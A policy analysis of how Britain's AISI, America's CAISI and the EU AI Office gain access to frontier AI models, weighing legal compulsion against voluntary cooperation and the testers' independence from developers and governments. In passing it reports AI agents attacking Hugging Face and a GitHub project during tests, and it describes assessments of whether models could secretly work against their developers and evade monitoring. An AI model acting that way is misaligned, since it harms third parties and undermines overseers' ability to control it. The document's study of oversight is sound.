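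The first formal requests for information followed within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, perhaps because the requests went out in batches. Mondaq describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48.

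The companies probably had to answer, though this is not entirely clear. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, and under Article 91 a developer "shall supply" the information. But Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled the requests "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that for some AI products, as opposed to the models behind them, companies may ignore a simple request and risk a fine only if they reply and mislead the Commission. Article 91 contains no such exception for models. Virkkunen said in November that every company had replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, so the Commission has not had to establish whether they were obliged to.

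OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the office found them insufficient before it sent its formal requests. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

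By early December the Commission had not announced any evaluations, orders or fines under these powers. Unnamed sources in a Bloomberg story, summarised in Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026), said the Commission was planning to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month.

Any fine would probably take a long time, judging by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that the Commission has opened more than a dozen cases under that law since April 2023. It has reached preliminary findings against companies 20 times but has fined only AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). Some cases have gone on for years. The Commission says its decisions have to survive in court and that it would rather improve services than punish companies. A case about refused access to a model should be simpler because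 the facts would be easier to establish, but even a few months would be too long to wait for a test before release.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 election manifesto, but its government has not introduced a bill. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for wide-ranging AI legislation. Two months later the Commons business committee criticised AISI's lack of a legal power to obtain models. Ministers instead lobbied Washington and increased AISI's funding that autumn, and their assurances about access depended on goodwill.

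Several American senators want compulsory rules. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a newer bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI, and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

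At that rate, a single violation lasting 30 days would cost $7.5 million. A company expecting much more than that from an early launch might decide to pay. The European maximum is harder to treat as a business expense because it grows with the company's turnover. Either kind of penalty would help government testers only if the law also required developers to hand over their models.

Illinois has passed an audit law that developers satisfy by using private auditors. The state then has less need to hire specialists or buy computing power, and an audit doesn't depend on the company's goodwill the way a government test does now. But private auditors usually can't use classified information about weapons or foreign hackers. An audit also does little for a body like CAISI unless the auditor has to share its evidence, so the government could still lack its own results even after the public received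 a certificate.

### The case for compulsion

The main argument for a legal power is that it would stop a developer from withholding the model that testers most need to see. AISI's experience with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos 5.1 supports this argument. Voluntary disclosure also proved weak in Brussels, where the AI Office had to follow up on documents that two leading developers had chosen to provide.

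A law can also put companies on equal terms. Under a voluntary system, a company that gives testers time and information may launch later than a rival that gives them little. The Commission can ask every developer selling in Europe the same questions, including those that have no relationship with a testing body. However, the Act lets the Commission decide whom to investigate, so companies with the same duties may still be treated differently.

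Supporters of compulsion also argue that legal access would survive a change of government or a dispute with a company. They are partly right. British access to American models stopped and restarted in September and October without any published rule, whereas only new legislation could remove the Commission's powers. But the Commission could stop using those powers under political pressure, and legislators can change the law. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, before the Commission's powers over models took effect.

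### The case for cooperation

Defenders of the voluntary approach say that companies tell a trusted partner more than they would tell a regulator. OpenAI, for example, helped AISI extensively with its safeguard tests in 2025, though no law required it to. If the information could lead to a fine of several hundred million euros, a company's lawyers would probably check it before the company shared it. An engineer might also hesitate to mention an odd result that the company did not yet understand.

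So far, cooperation has also been faster. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and in April 2026 AISI had results on Mythos Preview while European authorities were still waiting for access. Under its own rules, the Commission would have had to establish grounds for an evaluation, consult the member states, issue a decision and wait for the developer to comply.

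The Commission had no enforcement powers in April, which makes these comparisons less decisive. AISI's head start and larger technical staff may also explain its better access. The fairest test would compare what one developer told AISI and the AI Office about the same model after August, but those exchanges are mostly secret. The incidents in July offer only a rough comparison. AISI published a detailed study of the GitHub attack in October, with Anthropic's help, while in November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. But the attack came from AISI's own computers and AISI already had the transcripts, whereas the Commission was asking about events inside other organisations.

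The two approaches can also work together. The AI Act allows a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests either information or access, and Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as "very cooperative". A developer has more reason to settle matters informally if the alternative is an order for its weights. The risk is that the same office may fine a developer soon after asking it for frank disclosure.

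Britain could reduce that risk with a law that gives AISI the right to test models, leaves penalties to a separate regulator, and limits how that regulator could use what AISI learned. Companies might still fear that a bad result would reach the regulator, and the government could hardly promise to ignore a serious danger. But companies already accept that AISI briefs ministers and security agencies. The better evidence supports relying on cooperation for daily work and keeping a legal power in reserve, because AISI loses the benefits of cooperation when a company stops cooperating.

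### What a law cannot fix

A country's power over a foreign developer comes mainly from its market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a British law on models sold in Britain would not have covered it. Parliament could go further and require developers to give the government access to all their advanced models as a condition of selling any of them. Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to choose between sharing Mythos 5.1 and withdrawing Fable 5.1 from British customers. The EU could make this threat more credibly because its market is much larger. If the company chose to withdraw, however, British or European businesses would be harmed.

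A ban by the developer's home government is even harder to overcome. When the US ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June, the company could not have complied with a foreign demand for the model without breaking American law. A company with its staff, offices and servers in the United States would almost certainly obey the US government. The Commission could fine it or keep its model off the European market, but neither would let European officials test the model.

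A legal duty would be more useful against informal pressure, such as the White House's September request to withhold models from British testers. A developer could reply that British law required it to give access. American officials could then issue a formal order, but they would have to find a legal basis for it and defend it in public. An access law might therefore have shortened or prevented the autumn interruption, though not the one in June.

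A legal power to demand access does not provide skilled testers either. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing, and according to Arab48 the office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. The Commission can appoint these experts to run an evaluation without a further selection process, but it has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against conflicts of interest, but many of the people with the most experience of testing advanced models got it by working for the companies that make them.

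The Commission can make a developer provide fast inference, which it could not get with money alone. The Commission still needs its own tests, which can take months to build, and the machines to run them. If it took a copy of the weights instead of using the developer's servers, it would also need enough chips to run the model and security good enough to keep out foreign spies.

A power tied to release may also come too late. Developers can use a model for months before selling it, and the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not while serving customers. In late November or early December 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude models not yet available to the public had solved some of the equations behind two encryption standards, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Governments rely on such standards to protect their communications, so they would want to examine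 a model with this ability as soon as it existed, whether or not Anthropic planned to sell it.

Hungary has proposed requiring independent evaluators inside the laboratories that develop the most advanced models, Newsbomb reports. The evaluators could see a model during training and notice if the company began using it for dangerous work. However, Hungary made the proposal to EU ministers, and most of the laboratories it would need to cover are in the United States. The EU could make access to its market conditional on accepting European evaluators, but the evaluators would still need American permission to enter the country and see the models.

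## Can a testing body that relies on developers be independent of them?

A testing body may miss a danger because it lacks time or access. It may also find a danger but play it down to stay on good terms with the developer, and outsiders would have more trouble noticing that. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME in early 2025 that the institute wanted "to preserve our relationships with labs", and that this was hard to avoid in a voluntary system. AISI and CAISI also depend on their own governments, which set their budgets and can decide what they publish.

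### How a developer could influence a test

Developers have several opportunities to influence government tests. Published sources do not show that any developer has used one to get a gentler finding.

| Possible influence | What published sources show | What remains only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which models to submit | Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its March 2025 launch, and AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | A developer holds back a model because it expects a bad result |
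| Setting the timing | AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A developer shortens a test so that testers miss a flaw |
| Seeing results before publication | AISI shares results with developers so that they can fix problems | A developer persuades AISI to soften or drop a finding |
| Supplying information that testers cannot check | OpenAI gave METR, a private tester, a summary statement without the underlying results | A developer misleads a state testing body |
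| Ending access | No published agreement obliges a developer to keep supplying models | A developer cuts off a testing body to punish it for a finding |
| Exchanging staff | AISI has recruited from the companies it tests | Testers go easy on a past or future employer |

A developer that chooses which models to submit could distort a testing body's record even if the testers do everything right. Suppose a company releases five models in a year and correctly suspects that one has a serious flaw. If it submits only the other four and they do well, each of AISI's reports will be accurate, but the public will see four good results out of four when the company's true record is four out of five.

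Showing results to the developer first lets the company fix a flaw before criminals read about it, and its engineers may spot a mistake in the test. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. A company that points out a broken tool is correcting the method, but one that asks AISI to call a risk "moderate" instead of "high" is negotiating over the conclusion. Neither AISI nor the companies have published rules that distinguish correction from negotiation.

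Testers might also censor themselves without any threat from a developer. The closest thing to a documented case is the government's 2023 decision to drop its request for model weights. TIME reports that officials privately came to think asking had been a mistake. But that decision affected access rather than findings, and Irving said AISI would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed the weights.

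Staff move between AISI and AI companies. Mint reports that AISI has hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took a pay cut. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco, according to the think tank CEPA.

A more senior move caused a dispute in September 2026. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The case shows how closely the company's circle and the government's overlap, but it isn't evidence about AISI's tests, because ARIA is a separate body.

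A tester who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to be lenient with it. A former employee could be too lenient or, after leaving unhappily, too harsh. Still, if AISI refused to hire from AI developers, it would lose many of the people who know best where to look for faults.

### The critics' case

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, praised AISI's technical ability but said AISI relied on voluntary cooperation and had too little connection to regulators. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and step in when testers find harms.

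Two parliamentary committees made similar criticisms that autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out that British regulators cannot test an AI system before release or block one that poses an unacceptable risk, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports. The Commons business committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The business committee wants a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training and delay a release.

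Suppose AISI finds a serious flaw a week before launch and the company decides to launch anyway. AISI can tell ministers, but ministers have no specific power to stop the release. AISI can publish a warning, but the company might then withhold its next model from AISI. According to a member of the House of Lords, something close to this happened with Fable 5.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that AISI can no longer take the companies' goodwill for granted. They suggest that AISI put more effort into other work, such as helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers and researching ways to trace what AI agents do. Developers could not stop that work, but ministers would not learn from it what the next model can do.

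These critics mainly object to AISI's lack of power, which is a separate problem from bias. AISI could report all its results honestly and still be unable to make a company act on them.

### AISI's record

AISI's defenders can point to many findings that are unfavorable to developers. The Indian Express reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that its staff got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. According to TIME, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested a version of Claude and found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards.

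Findings like these are less awkward for a company than they look, because it won't lose customers to a safer rival if every model has gaps. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* mentions that protection varies between companies, but its summary of the results doesn't name the ones that do worse.

A finding that singles out one company is better evidence of independence, and AISI's study of the Mythos 5 attack singled out Anthropic. About a month after AISI first reported the attack, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests. The evidence mostly suggests that this was not retaliation, since AISI was not the only foreign organisation left out and Anthropic kept helping with the investigation.

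Defenders also cite the flaws that developers have fixed. CEPA's article, whose author holds a Google public policy fellowship, credits AISI with finding more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and reports that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. But OpenAI's own safety report described one attack that the company was still working to fix. Fixes show that cooperation is useful, but they are weak evidence of independence, because a company has good reason to welcome a private warning that saves it from public embarrassment.

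The state pays AISI's staff regardless of what they find, so their jobs don't depend on contracts with developers. This is probably their strongest protection against commercial pressure. But it doesn't cover the institute's other ties to the industry, such as its use of Amazon's cloud, and it doesn't guarantee access to the next model.

### What would bias look like?

Harsher findings for models that AISI tested without permission would not by themselves show that it is easier on cooperative developers. Most of those models are open-weight, and anyone can strip them of safeguards, so they would look worse even to a fair tester. A better check would be to remove the companies' names from the raw results, ask outside experts to rate how serious each problem is, and compare their ratings with AISI's published wording.

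The time that experts need to get around a model's safeguards would be more informative than a count of models with flaws, since AISI finds flaws in all of them. According to the government's summary, that time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

Researchers would also have few models to compare. If AISI reported a severe flaw in 9 of 10 models tested without permission and in 6 of 10 that developers had volunteered, the difference could be due to chance. Distributing the 15 flaws at random among the 20 models would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 15% of the time.

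Missing reports could be another sign of bias, but they are hard to interpret. TIME revealed in 2025 that AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release. Two of TIME's sources said the test had found no significant new risks, so AISI probably didn't stay silent to hide a serious problem.

Publication delays are easier to measure. AISI published results on the alarming Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced it, while the 2024 joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came four weeks after that model's release. If AISI were delaying bad news, we would expect the opposite. But researchers can measure delays only for reports that AISI has published.

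AISI may also be blunter with ministers than with the public. Mint's columnist writes that staff, who have signed strict non-disclosure agreements, privately voice concerns about new AI systems, and that many want more government intervention. Those are views about policy, so they don't show that AISI is hiding test results.

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the next day the public got a rare look at their private advice. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes them as believing, with great uncertainty, that AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

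In 2024 the Commons science committee asked for much of the information needed to check for bias. Its request, quoted by Computer Weekly, was for a list of the models AISI had tested before release, a summary of the findings, and any changes that developers had made or declined to make. It also asked which models AISI had failed to get, and why. Two years later, ministers still won't name the models.

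Outsiders can compare AISI's reports with the developers' own safety reports and repeat its tests on open-weight models, but they can't see how many tests went unpublished, what was in a draft before the developer read it, or which fixes a company refused. The public record contains no proof that AISI favours developers, but it would probably look the same if AISI favoured them slightly.

### Pressure from the tester's own government

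Governments have interfered with their testing bodies more openly than developers have. The clearest case is the Trump administration's reported order that stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, promotes American industry, and the centre's work has to fit the president's views. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so a CAISI director who signed a letter like AISI's would be contradicting him.

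British ministers have shaped what AISI studies. Announcing the institute's new name in February 2025, the technology secretary said its scientists "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and would concentrate on weapons, cyber attacks and loss of human control (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* cites a Politico report that AISI's website had stopped giving "public accountability" as a reason for testing models. Transformer saw the change mainly as an attempt to please Trump, but thought the narrower focus was sensible.

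The AI Now Institute, a research group, was more critical. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, it saw AISI's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of AI, which AI Now considers risky.

Elected ministers are entitled to decide what a public body studies, and a narrow remit does not make its results wrong, but it does leave gaps. For example, AISI is unlikely to tell a company that its model treats job applicants unfairly.

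The government's economic aims could also affect AISI. In the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle presented the institute's work as necessary for the government's plan to create wealth through AI. That plan gives ministers a reason to want good tests, because businesses avoid technology they don't trust, but also a reason to avoid quarrels with companies that might invest in Britain. By September 2026 the AI minister was working for both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which brought responsibility for AI safety closer to trade policy.

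AISI's November letter is therefore better evidence of its independence from companies than from ministers. Burnham quoted the letter's warning to MPs while calling for international AI rules, so the warning supported his policy. AISI will publish proposed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. Publishing a report that undermined the government's position in those talks would be a harder test of its independence from ministers.

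One possible solution is to move AISI out of its ministry. A 2024 report from the Tony Blair Institute proposed making it an independent arm's-length body without regulatory powers, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the report, and its opposition to giving AISI regulatory powers suited their employers. The government's planned AI bill would have made AISI an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, but ministers never introduced the bill.

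Such a body could publish without a minister's approval if the law allowed it. Ministers would still control its budget, and it might lose some of its close contact with the security agencies. Parliament would also want to oversee it more closely, given the complaint in Byrne's letter about AISI's slow reply to MPs.

### Are private assessors freer?

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four private assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies had signed with Trump in September. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

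| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Whether models behave as intended, and how well OpenAI monitors them, during its largest run of reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave |
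| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find faults |

OpenAI says it will share source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), depending on the task. Assessors can also question the engineers who did the work. A tester can use checkpoints to find out when in training an unwanted behavior appeared, and training data to look for the cause. AISI's researchers lacked that kind of information when they tried to explain why Mythos 5 attacked a real project.

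Neither AISI nor CAISI is known to have as much access. No published account of AISI's 2025 safeguard tests at OpenAI mentions checkpoints, source code or training data, though a private contract might provide them. OpenAI's promises to the four assessors are new, and nobody can judge them properly until the first reports come out.

Better access does not make these assessors independent of OpenAI, which chose them and agreed their tasks. ITPro does not report who is paying. If OpenAI is, an assessor that wants a second contract has a reason to be tactful, unlike AISI's salaried staff. Goodfire will publish its findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI was also under heavy pressure when it announced the agreements, since California had sued it that week over a series of safety incidents. It could become less generous with access when the pressure eases.

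Private assessors have more freedom from governments. No minister sets their research programme, and the order that silenced CAISI did not apply to METR. But the US government can restrict the models they test. Apollo has its headquarters in London, so an export order like the one in June 2026 could cut its British staff off from those models as easily as AISI's staff.

The two kinds of tester could check each other. If METR and AISI examined the same model and only one reported a serious flaw, journalists and MPs could ask the other why it had not.

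### Possible remedies

**Publishing access terms** would cost little and would not need a new law. Brundage and colleagues note that companies usually write a separate contract for each tester and that the public rarely sees the terms. If AISI published a standard contract, outsiders could see whether a developer may comment on drafts and whether one company had negotiated more lenient terms than another. AISI could leave out technical details that might help a thief. Publication alone would not stop a developer from withdrawing.

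**A right to publish** would deal with bias more directly. The contract could give a developer 30 days to fix flaws and correct errors, after which AISI could publish its findings, leaving out any instructions for an attack. AISI could also list the changes the developer asked for and say which ones it accepted. A company that disliked this could stop volunteering models, so the right would work best if every major developer accepted it at the same time. The right would also have to bind ministers, or a government could still do to AISI what the Trump administration did to CAISI.

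**Minimum test windows** would strengthen the evidence behind a clean result. The EU code's 20 business days are about four weeks. In that time, one GPT-6 Astra agent could finish 15 consecutive runs of Zero Energy, compared with three in one week. If a model could break in on one run in ten, the chance of seeing no break-in would fall from 73% with three runs to about 21% with 15. Companies would object to waiting four weeks for every small update, and the window would have to apply to a nearly final version of the model.

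**Disclosure of refusals** is the easiest of these remedies to start. Once a model was on sale, AISI could report that it had asked for early access and not received it. It would not need the developer's agreement, and waiting until release would protect the company's launch plans. Under such a rule, the public could have learned about Mythos 5.1 from AISI instead of a newspaper. The report should give the reason for a refusal, because a company obeying its own government deserves less blame than one avoiding a test. Ministers would have to give up their current secrecy, and AISI might worry about offending companies, but a testing body has very little leverage if it can't disclose that it was refused access.

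**Pooled access** would let allied institutes share a model or the results of testing it. A developer could then deal with one group under one set of security rules, perhaps based on the framework that Hurel and colleagues propose. It could not reward the institute that asked the fewest questions. AISI and its American counterpart have pooled access on a small scale since 2024. A larger pool would increase the risk of leaks, and the US government could still tell American companies to exclude foreign institutes.

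Britain might also hesitate, since pooling would mean giving up some of its advantage in early access to models. In August 2026 the AI minister called that access "really, really unique", shared only with the United States, according to ITPro's *Reports*. But Burnham has since offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

Conflict-of-interest rules could reduce the risks from staff movement. Brundage and colleagues recommend that assessors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between a testing body and a company, in either direction. A long wait would make recruitment harder for AISI, which already pays less than its competitors. Barring new recruits from testing their former employer's models for a year or two would be less of a burden, provided AISI had enough other experts to do the work.
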